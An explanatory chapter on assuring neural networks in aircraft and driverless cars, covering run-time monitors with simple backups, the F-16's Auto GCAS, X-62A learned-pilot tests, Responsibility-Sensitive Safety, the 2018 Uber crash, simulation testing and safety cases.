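The team also changed the network to make it easier to verify. Some of its functions had no upper limit, so an intermediate value could in principle grow too large for its number format. The team replaced them with functions that keep each value between 0 and 1, then used interval bounds, as in the two-neuron example, to show that no layer could exceed its range. They stored the weights in a data file, separate from the code, and limited the weights' total size. Retraining therefore changes only that file, as long as the new weights stay within the limit.

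On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9 percent of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight, against a limit of 3 percent. Because the installed version produced the same outputs as the trained network, the team could apply this result to it without repeating the test. The installed version also reproduces all the trained network's mistakes, so the evidence for its accuracy depends on the quality of the earlier tests.

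A landing camera's network would be far larger than the weight estimator and would probably need an accelerator, a chip built for the multiplications that networks use. The usual compilers for such chips rearrange a network in so many ways that engineers struggle to trace the result back to the original. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler compiler that saves the output of each step for inspection. The paper demonstrates it in simulation on LeNet-5, a small 1990s network that reads handwritten digits. The accelerator stores inputs and weights as 8-bit integers, which are coarser than the 10-bit format that failed for the weight estimator. Networks that classify images often tolerate 8 bits, but a landing camera has to measure a position to within a few pixels, so its developers would have to show that 8 bits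 are precise enough.

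## Limit a learned component with a monitor and a simple backup

Engineers can't prove that the landing camera's network will be right about every image, but they can try to limit the harm when it is wrong. With run-time assurance, a monitor checks the less trusted component while it operates and switches to a simpler, trusted one when the aircraft reaches a set limit.

The method grew out of the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to the 1990s. An advanced controller that is not fully verified runs the machine while the machine stays well inside its safe limits. When the machine approaches those limits, a decision module hands control to a basic, verified controller. In 2001, Lui Sha, the computer scientist most closely associated with Simplex, gave the example of the Boeing 777, which backs up its new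 control laws with a secondary set based on those of the older 747.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets requirements for this pattern, mainly for drones. A "complex function", such as a neural network, normally controls the aircraft. An input manager checks incoming data, and a safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour or the function's output with set limits. If the monitor detects a problem, a switch passes control to a recovery function. The designer must develop everything except the complex function to the level that the safety assessment requires.

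The arrangement protects the aircraft only where the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can correct it. If the monitor works at any height but the recovery manoeuvre needs 100 feet, the aircraft is protected only above 100 feet, and the standard does not allow the designer to rely on the arrangement below that.

Run-time assurance makes the learned component easier to change. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety proof concerns the monitor and the backup, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof each time they retrain the network.

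### Where to put the switching limit

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine within its limits. A machine can be within its limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and Mote give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time.

Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the backup slows it at 6 m/s². Half a second passes between the vehicle crossing the limit and the brakes taking effect. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time.

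| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Braking from 20 m/s | 20² ÷ (2 × 6) | 33.3 |
| Travel during the delay | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 10.4 |
| Extra braking, because the speed has risen to 21.5 m/s | 21.5² ÷ (2 × 6) − 33.3 | 5.2 |
| Possible error in the distance sensor | | 2.0 |
| Switching limit | Sum | 50.9 |

A designer who considered only the first row would set the limit almost 18 metres too close to the wall. Even 51 metres is safe only if the assumptions hold. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s², it could still hit the wall at 45 km/h.

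Moving the limit out to 70 metres would cover the wet road but cause false alarms. A controller designed to brake gently, at 3 m/s², would start braking about 67 metres from the wall, so the monitor would interrupt it before it began. ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth.

Designers usually prove in advance that the backup works from every state inside the limit. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with a check during operation. The system accepts a new command only if it can calculate a series of backup commands that would keep the machine safe afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the last series that passed the check. Even the backup can then be a neural network, but the check still depends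 on an accurate model of the machine.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The best-known system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which supervises fighter pilots. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or become disoriented, and then fly a working aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes accounted for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The system entered service with the US Air Force in late 2014. ASTM uses this type of system as a worked example, with the pilot as the unassured function.

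Auto GCAS uses navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would take if it started a recovery immediately. In a recovery, the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The system starts the recovery when the predicted path would barely clear the terrain.

The height needed depends on the aircraft's speed and attitude. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots with the wings level, a 5 g pull-up at constant speed takes about 1,000 feet. If the aircraft first needs 1.5 seconds to roll level, it loses another 700 feet.

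Waiting until the last moment keeps the system from interfering with the pilot. If it acted two seconds earlier in that dive, it would take over about 950 feet higher, where a pilot practising an attack might still intend to pull up. The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. To test for nuisance activations, pilots flew low passes and steep dives and pulled up as late as they found comfortable. Engineers could then check that the system would have acted even later.

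In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, in a count from about 2019. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. These counts show that the system saves lives, but we can't calculate its success rate from them because neither source gives the number of crashes it failed to prevent.

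Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting Auto GCAS to two types of carrier aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will get it soon.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force has used similar protection to fly learned controllers on a full-sized fighter. The X-62A is a modified F-16 with a system of "safety trips" that dates from the 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board.

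AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, on 12 flights. AFRL said the automatic safety trips let engineers change an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. In 2023 the agents fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights, but it does not give the number of automatic trips, which would be better evidence of how often the agents approached a limit.

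In April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that tested additional safety rules to keep agents within limits set by the operator.

The backup in these tests has advantages that it would not have on an airliner near the ground. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed X-62A test in which a neural network would join formation with another aircraft. It assumes daylight, clear weather, a safety pilot and enough height to rule out hitting the ground. The safety trips also confine experiments to a small part of what the aircraft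 can do, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

A sudden switch can be a hazard in itself, so some designs blend the two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

with λ = e^(−βh). Here h is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now, and β sets how early the backup begins to intervene. If h is a height and β is 0.01 per foot, the backup has 5 percent of the control with 300 feet to spare, 61 percent with 50 feet and all of it at zero.

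In September 2024, a human pilot tested this on the X-62A by deliberately trying to break the limits. All 14 tests were counted as successes, although the measured load exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g in one of them. The real aircraft responded with a slight delay and overshot, while the simplified model used in the calculation had no overshoot.

### A list of the network's mistakes

When a network reproduces a table, engineers can find its mistakes before flight. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, apply this to collision avoidance. They compare the network's advice with every entry in the original table. Where the network is wrong, they store the correct answer in a smaller table, the safety net. In operation, the program checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

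They tested the design on two simplified systems based on early versions of ACAS X.

| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65 percent | 97.77 percent |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every entry, however bad the network is, though a worse network makes the safety net larger. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's learning assurance objectives by construction, since nobody has to estimate how well the network will do on untested entries.

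This guarantee does not hold between entries. The program rounds the aircraft's actual situation to the nearest entry, whereas the original systems interpolate between entries. An earlier safety net by another team covered continuous regions, but only for a restricted set of speeds and times. Agreement with the table also doesn't ensure that the table's advice is good.

The memory saving is also doubtful. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a 4 GiB table for a much more detailed version of ACAS X. But their program needs only the best advice for each entry, which fits in one byte, so a plain table for the same two systems would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the networks and safety nets together. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the larger system to about 20 MiB. The full ACAS X would need far more entries, and they do not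 claim that their sizes apply to it.

A landing camera cannot use this design, because no table lists the correct runway position for every possible image.

### A monitor for the landing camera

The camera's monitor has to judge each estimate in flight, and its own errors then matter. Suppose the network is dangerously wrong once in 10,000 landings, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the misses are independent of whatever misled the network, an undetected error occurs once in 10 million landings:

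10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

Now suppose fog misled the network and also makes the monitor miss one error in ten. The result is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵

The first result is 100 times the limit of 10⁻⁹, and the second is 10,000 times the limit. A monitor, like a redundant channel, gives less protection if the same cause can make both it and the component it checks fail.

A monitor that examines the same camera image is especially exposed to this. One that uses satellite navigation is not affected by fog. It can be less accurate than the camera guidance it checks, and even too inaccurate to steer by, because it only has to catch large errors. How much less accurate it can be depends on how quickly the backup works.

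In the earlier touchdown example, the middle of the aircraft had to stay within 16 metres of the centreline. Suppose bad guidance moves the aircraft sideways at 2 metres per second, and it needs four seconds to detect the problem and climb clear, so it drifts 8 metres. If we allow another 3 metres for error in the satellite position, the monitor has to act when the two sources differ by 5 metres. If their ordinary errors follow bell curves with standard deviations of 2.1 and 1.5 metres, the sources will differ by at least that much on about one landing in 20 even when both are working properly. Cutting the response time to two seconds allows a limit of 9 metres and reduces false alarms to about one landing in 2,000.

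The usual backup is to climb away, but this is unsafe near the ground. An airliner on approach sinks at about 12 feet per second. If it takes two seconds to respond and then slows its descent by 3 feet per second every second, it loses about 50 feet before it starts to climb. If the backup takes over below that height, the wheels will touch the ground. Airliners can survive a brief touch on a runway during an aborted landing, but here the monitor has intervened because the aircraft may not be over the runway.

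Other traffic can also make the backup unsafe. An aircraft that climbs away may turn into the path of another on a parallel approach, and a car that stops in a motorway lane can be hit from behind. Intervening on false data can injure people even when an aircraft has plenty of height. Qantas flight 72's stall protection did this when it pushed the nose down, and it would have done no harm if it had stayed inactive.

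Auto GCAS avoids most of these difficulties. It checks the aircraft's path against a stored map, so whatever confuses the pilot does not affect the monitor. Pulling up is also nearly always safe for a fighter about to hit the ground.

### Can the network then have a lower assurance level?

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an architecture intended to keep a system safe even if a learned component behaves unexpectedly. If the monitor and backup achieve this, the network's errors lead only to abandoned landings, and the manufacturer has little reason to develop the network to level A.

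ARP4754B's rule for independent parts partly supports this argument, because it could allow a level C network with a level A monitor and backup. ASTM goes further by allowing a complex function that was developed without following any aviation process.

The arithmetic limits how far the level can fall. If the network is wrong once in ten landings instead of once in 10,000, the monitor can miss no more than one error in 100 million, and the aircraft would abandon a tenth of its landings. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence about the network's error rate even if the monitor is excellent. ASTM tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed function.

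A lower level is easier to justify where the monitor can measure the danger directly and the backup works from anywhere the network might take the aircraft. A drone that must stay inside a boundary over empty land meets both conditions if it has reliable position data and can stop or land immediately. The landing camera in fog meets neither condition in the last 50 feet, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify a lower level for its network there.

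### A safe gap between cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, applies similar reasoning to driverless cars. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. A learned planner can propose any maneuver, but fixed rules check whether the car has enough room and require it to brake or steer away if it doesn't.

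The rule for following another car extends the calculation for the wall:

safe gap = v_r × t + ½ × a × t² + (v_r + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at b_f at most. The last term accounts for the front car's stopping distance.

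The gap depends heavily on the assumed braking when both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is half a second and the acceleration a is 3 m/s².

| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 64 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m |
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 23 m |

The cautious gap of 83 metres encourages other drivers to cut in, but a car that keeps a gap of 23 metres will crash if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². No proof can show which values are reasonable. The engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that such models should make about other road users but does not specify their values.

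RSS also has rules for cutting in, giving way and driving where parked cars block the view. Its central claim is that a car that follows all its rules will never cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everyone followed them. A car that follows the rules can still be hit by a driver who doesn't, such as one who runs a red light.

The claim also assumes that the car knows where everything is. If its sensors and networks miss a stopped lorry, RSS cannot calculate a gap to it, and the car drives on. Mobileye proposes separate sensing systems, so that a dangerous mistake requires more than one of them to fail. This protection again depends on how independent their errors are.

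## Assess learned perception, prediction and planning in driverless cars

An automatic landing system follows a path that people fixed in advance, through airspace that controllers keep clear. A driverless car has to find the other road users, predict where each might go and choose its own path, which then affects what the others do. For example, a pedestrian who sees the car slow down may decide to cross. A control law still operates the steering and brakes, but learned software increasingly supplies the path it follows.

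### A pedestrian between two parked vans

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 40 km/h when someone's head and shoulders appear between two parked vans, about 20 metres ahead. The software has four jobs:

1. **Detection.** A network examines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It gives a 55 percent chance that the shape is a pedestrian and 45 percent that it is part of a van.
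2. **Tracking.** The software links successive detections to estimate speed. If each position is typically off by 20 centimetres and the car takes ten measurements a second, a speed based on two measurements is typically off by 2.8 metres per second, twice walking pace. After half a second, the error is about 0.5.
3. **Prediction.** Another network gives a 40 percent chance that the pedestrian will step into the road, 50 percent that they will wait and 10 percent that they will turn back.
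4. **Planning.** The software compares possible paths, and brakes if the chance of someone entering its path exceeds 10 percent.

Now suppose the detector is off by ten percentage points, and the software passes on only the likelier label.

| Stage | Original estimate | Ten points lower |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pedestrian 55 percent, van 45 percent | Pedestrian 45 percent, van 55 percent |
| Label passed on | Pedestrian | Part of a parked van |
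| Tracking | Moving towards the road | Stationary |
| Chance of entering the road | 40 percent | 1 percent |
| Planning | Brake | Continue |

Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h starts to respond when a pedestrian is 15 metres away. If it needs 0.3 seconds to apply the brakes and then slows at 7 m/s², it stops with almost 3 metres to spare. If a wrong label delays the response by half a second, the car is still travelling at 22 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

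The error would matter less if the detector passed on both probabilities. The chance of someone entering the road would then be about 19 percent (0.45 × 40 + 0.55 × 1), and the car would still brake.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software interpreted her.

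| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
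| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and started a new prediction, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact and needed about 28 metres to stop at its braking limit, so a correct prediction even then could have prevented the crash.

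The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried about false alarms. It relied on the operator to act in the meantime, but the software gave no warning when the pause began. After the pause, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

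Braking at the limit of 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit at about 35 mph.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. The operator had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to counter the inattention that automation encourages.

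The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system turned it off when Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought their radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to allow hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision.

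### Separate modules or a single network

Uber's design had distinct stages, which let investigators find the step that went wrong. But a staged design loses information when engineers choose badly what each stage passes to the next. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that a modular system was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla replaced its modular system with a network trained end to end, from sensor data to driving. The British company Wayve also trains one network for the whole task.

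Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system with three connected parts. A fast encoder combines sensor data and identifies objects, a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. Waymo trains the parts together, so all three are adjusted to reduce errors in the final path. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a system trained this way can still have modules.

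| Design | What an assessor can inspect | What remains hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stages trained separately | Objects, tracks, predictions and the chosen path | How errors combine, unless someone tests the whole chain |
| Parts trained together | Objects, road map and the chosen path | The learned numbers that also pass between the parts |
| One network from sensors to path | The path and any extra outputs the developer adds | Whether the car braked for the pedestrian or for some other reason |

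An assessor can compare Waymo's list of objects with the objects that were there. If a network outputs only a path, the assessor may not notice that it missed a pedestrian until the path is wrong. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and Understanding AI suspects that the companies' designs differ less than any of them admit. Wayve's own diagram, for example, includes a "safety expert sub-system".

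Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate, AI-based layer that checks every path before the car follows it and rejects those that break physical limits or traffic laws or risk a collision. This layer resembles the run-time monitors used with other learned controllers and, like them, is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the system it checks. In Waymo's 2025 description, the decoder that generates the path also generates signals for checking it. If the check relies on the same list of objects as the decoder, it will approve a path through a pedestrian whom the encoder missed. Neither post reports how often the layer fails to reject a bad path.

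These errors matter more when nobody on board can correct them. Tesla said its taxis had driven 1 million miles without supervision by early September 2026 (Dow, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026). By the earlier mileage calculation, that distance provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that Tesla is already carrying passengers in some US cities in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

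### Why average error is a poor safety score

Developers often score a predictor by the average distance between where it predicted people would go and where they went. As with the landing camera, a low average can hide the errors that matter. If few people step out from between parked cars, a predictor that always predicts that people there will wait will score well but miss every person the car needed to brake for.

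Scoring planners by how closely their paths match a human driver's creates a similar problem. On one widely used test, a simple network that received only the car's speed and acceleration, with no information about the road, matched the best published methods.

Such comparisons are called open-loop tests because the planner's choice has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the planner's path, and the next image depends on where the car ends up. If the car drifts slightly left, the planner receives an image of a kind that is rare in recordings of careful human drivers, so its next error may be larger.

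*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners tested both open-loop and closed-loop. Among seven planners, the rank correlation between average path error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance. A newer open-loop score, which accounts for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, predicted closed-loop scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90 among eight planners.

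That result offers only limited reassurance about safety. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, and the planner with the best open-loop safety marks ranked only fifth on that score. Progress along the route predicted the closed-loop score better than avoiding collisions did (0.83 against 0.45). Both tests ran on computers, so the correlation does not establish that either predicts crashes on real roads.

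### Traffic that reacts

The simplest closed-loop simulations replay recorded traffic. If the simulated car brakes for a pedestrian and the original driver did not, the recorded car behind does not react and hits it. *AETHER* (2026) found that replay tests systematically count collisions caused by the simulation as planner failures. In *Apollo World* (2026), letting the other road users react raised the share of ordinary scenarios that passed the collision check from 92.3 to 98.9 percent, and prevented the collision in about 87 percent of the cases that had ended in one under replay.

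Somebody then has to decide how the simulated drivers behave. On a set of crowded scenes in *Apollo World*, the car collided in 2.1 percent of cases when the traffic was most cautious and 15.6 percent when it was most aggressive. A developer could therefore change the car's apparent collision rate sevenfold by changing only the simulated traffic. Making the simulated drivers match recorded behaviour more closely does not necessarily solve this. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), some models that reproduced recorded traffic more accurately reacted slightly worse when the car departed from the recording.

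The way test images are drawn can also affect a planner's results. *RECAST* (2026) tested one planner on the same backgrounds with the other road users drawn in two ways. The planner avoided collisions in 22 percent of runs with one method and 63 percent with the other.

### Choosing the scenarios

Developers take many scenarios from recordings. Waymo uses a program called the Critic to search its driving logs for problems, and engineers test improvements in simulation. Other scenarios are variations that no car has recorded. *CriticalScenes* (2026) turns ordinary recordings into scenes where another road user is on a collision course with the car. Waymo (2026) has a generative model that produces camera and lidar data for such events, including a vehicle driving the wrong way towards the car.

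Difficult test scenarios help find faults and compare planners, but turning the results into a crash rate requires knowing how often each scenario occurs. If people step out from between parked cars once every 10,000 kilometres and the car hits one in 1,000 of them, it has one such collision every 10 million kilometres. If people actually step out three times as often as assumed, the collision rate is three times as high.

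Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic are built from the same foundation model, so a flaw in that model could cause all three to fail. If the model poorly represents people pushing bicycles, the Driver may miss them, the Simulator may rarely produce realistic examples of them and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Collision reports and human reviewers provide a more independent check.

### Do simulated results match the road?

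In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested four planners at the driverless-car company Motional. Each planner ran in 717 half-minute simulations with replayed traffic, then drove on public roads in Las Vegas with a safety driver. The new planner, TreeIRL, searches for safe ways to adjust the car's speed and uses a learned score to choose the most human-like one.

| Planner | Front collisions per 100 simulations | Road miles | Miles per safety takeover |
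|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 4 | 116 | 7.7 |
| Learned score alone | 5 | 64 | 1.4 |
| Learned score with a safety filter | 3 | 88 | 6.8 |
| Search and learned score (TreeIRL) | 3 | 268 | 17.9 |

The planner that did worst in simulation also did worst on the road, but the differences between planners were much larger on the road. The last two planners tied in simulated front collisions, yet TreeIRL drove 2.6 times as far between takeovers. That ratio is based on only 13 and 15 takeovers, so the true value could plausibly be from about 1.3 to 5.6. Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgement, and when the team re-simulated them, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision.

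Luo, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), in *Sim2Val*, found much closer agreement on a narrower question. They paired 138 real drives through intersections and 75 around curves with simulated reconstructions of the same events. The correlation between the real and simulated values exceeded 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre.

They then used extra simulations to reduce the uncertainty in the real-world average. With n paired events, k extra simulations and a correlation of ρ, the remaining variance, as a share of the variance from road data alone, is

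1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)

For closest distance at intersections, 781 extra simulations made the 138 real events as informative as about 807 real events. With a correlation of 0.43, the same simulations would have reduced the variance by only 16 percent. When the team applied the method to a walking robot, the correlation was 0.07 and simulation barely helped.

The high correlation is partly expected because the simulator reconstructed drives that the same software had already made. Luo and colleagues also note that their method estimates averages and may not capture safety-critical cases. A simulator can reproduce a car's usual distance from other traffic and still be wrong about the one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 that ends in a collision.

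*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Many studies therefore cannot show, for example, whether more realistic images lead to more accurate safety results.

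### Hazards when nothing has broken

The Uber car's software reported no sensor or system failures on the trip that killed Herzberg. Hazards that arise without a malfunction fall outside ISO 26262 and its ASIL grades. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers them under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

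| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Keep the car's behaviour safe | No action needed, though testing may reveal them |
| **Hazardous** | Improve the system or restrict its use | Search for them and show that the remaining risk is low enough |

Engineers first look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness, such as low sun or a van hiding most of a pedestrian. They change the design or restrict where the car may drive, then test the known scenarios. They also run varied simulations and drive on roads to help find unknown scenarios. They compare the remaining risk with a limit set beforehand and keep watching for new hazards after release. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a supervising driver looking at a phone.

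An unexpected crash does not always come from an unknown hazard. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it could anticipate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document ISO can issue before it has a full standard. Developers following this one derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, control the quality of the data, test the trained model, analyse its errors and monitor it in service. The results support the vehicle's safety case. For the pedestrian detector, a requirement might limit how often it misses a half-hidden person 20 metres away for more than 0.3 seconds. The data would then have to include enough such people, including children, wheelchair users and people pushing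 bicycles.

However, finding and fixing hazards may barely reduce the risk. Philip Koopman, who testified about Toyota's software, argued in 2018 that driverless cars may face a huge number of different surprises, each extremely rare. If a car meets one dangerous surprise per million kilometres, its developer would find about 20 in 20 million kilometres of testing. Fixing every kind it found would barely lower the rate if many thousands of other kinds remained, each just as rare.

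| Kinds of surprise | How often each kind occurs | Reduction in risk after the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once per 10 million km | About 86 percent |
| 10,000 | Once per 10 billion km | About 0.2 percent |

Defenders of ISO 21448 can reply that it requires evidence about the total remaining risk, not a complete list of hazards. A general improvement can also remove many kinds of surprise, as when Uber made its software keep an object's history after relabelling it. But the developer still has to measure that total risk, which again requires enormous mileages.

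Critics also object that neither document sets a minimum detection rate, so two companies can follow the same process and accept very different risks. The argument for leaving out a number is that the acceptable rate depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and where it drives. A late detection that would kill someone at 100 km/h can be acceptable for a delivery robot moving at walking pace. This argument is convincing if an independent reviewer examines the limits the company chose, but US federal law does not require this before a car goes on sale.

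## Argue that a driverless car is safe enough and check it in service

A company that sets its own limits for a pedestrian detector still has to persuade somebody that a car that meets those limits is safe. Developers of driverless cars usually try to do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

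### A safety case for robotaxis in one city

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city, on streets with speed limits up to 45 mph and in any weather except snow. Its main claim is that the taxis pose no unreasonable risk under those conditions, and four narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars have fewer injury crashes than local drivers | Their simulated crash rate is below the human rate | 50 million simulated miles and 1 million road miles with safety drivers | Dangerous situations are as common in the simulator as in the city |
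| The cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes they meet | By the rule of three, 3,000 closures without an entry support this limit | 3,000 recorded closures, replayed through the software | The recorded closures resemble those the cars will meet |
| No single fault stops a car from braking or steering | Each function has an independent backup | A fault tree, and tests with deliberate faults | No common cause disables both |
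| The company will notice if another claim is false | Staff compare service data with a limit for each claim | Records from the trial period | The cars record the events that matter |

The claim about closed lanes has a clear limit and enough data to support it, but its assumption is weak. Suppose cones and signs marked all 3,000 recorded closures, but a police car or a line of trucks blocks the lane instead in 5 percent of the city's closures. If the cars drive into half of those, they enter 2.5 percent of all closures, 25 times the claimed limit. A fleet that meets 40 closures a day would enter one every day, instead of one every 25 days. Recording another 3,000 closures with cones would not reveal the problem.

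The company could compare its recordings with the city's roadworks permits to find which kinds of closure are missing, then record examples of those and keep the cars away from such closures in the meantime. It could also decide in advance how many entries would make it withdraw the claim.

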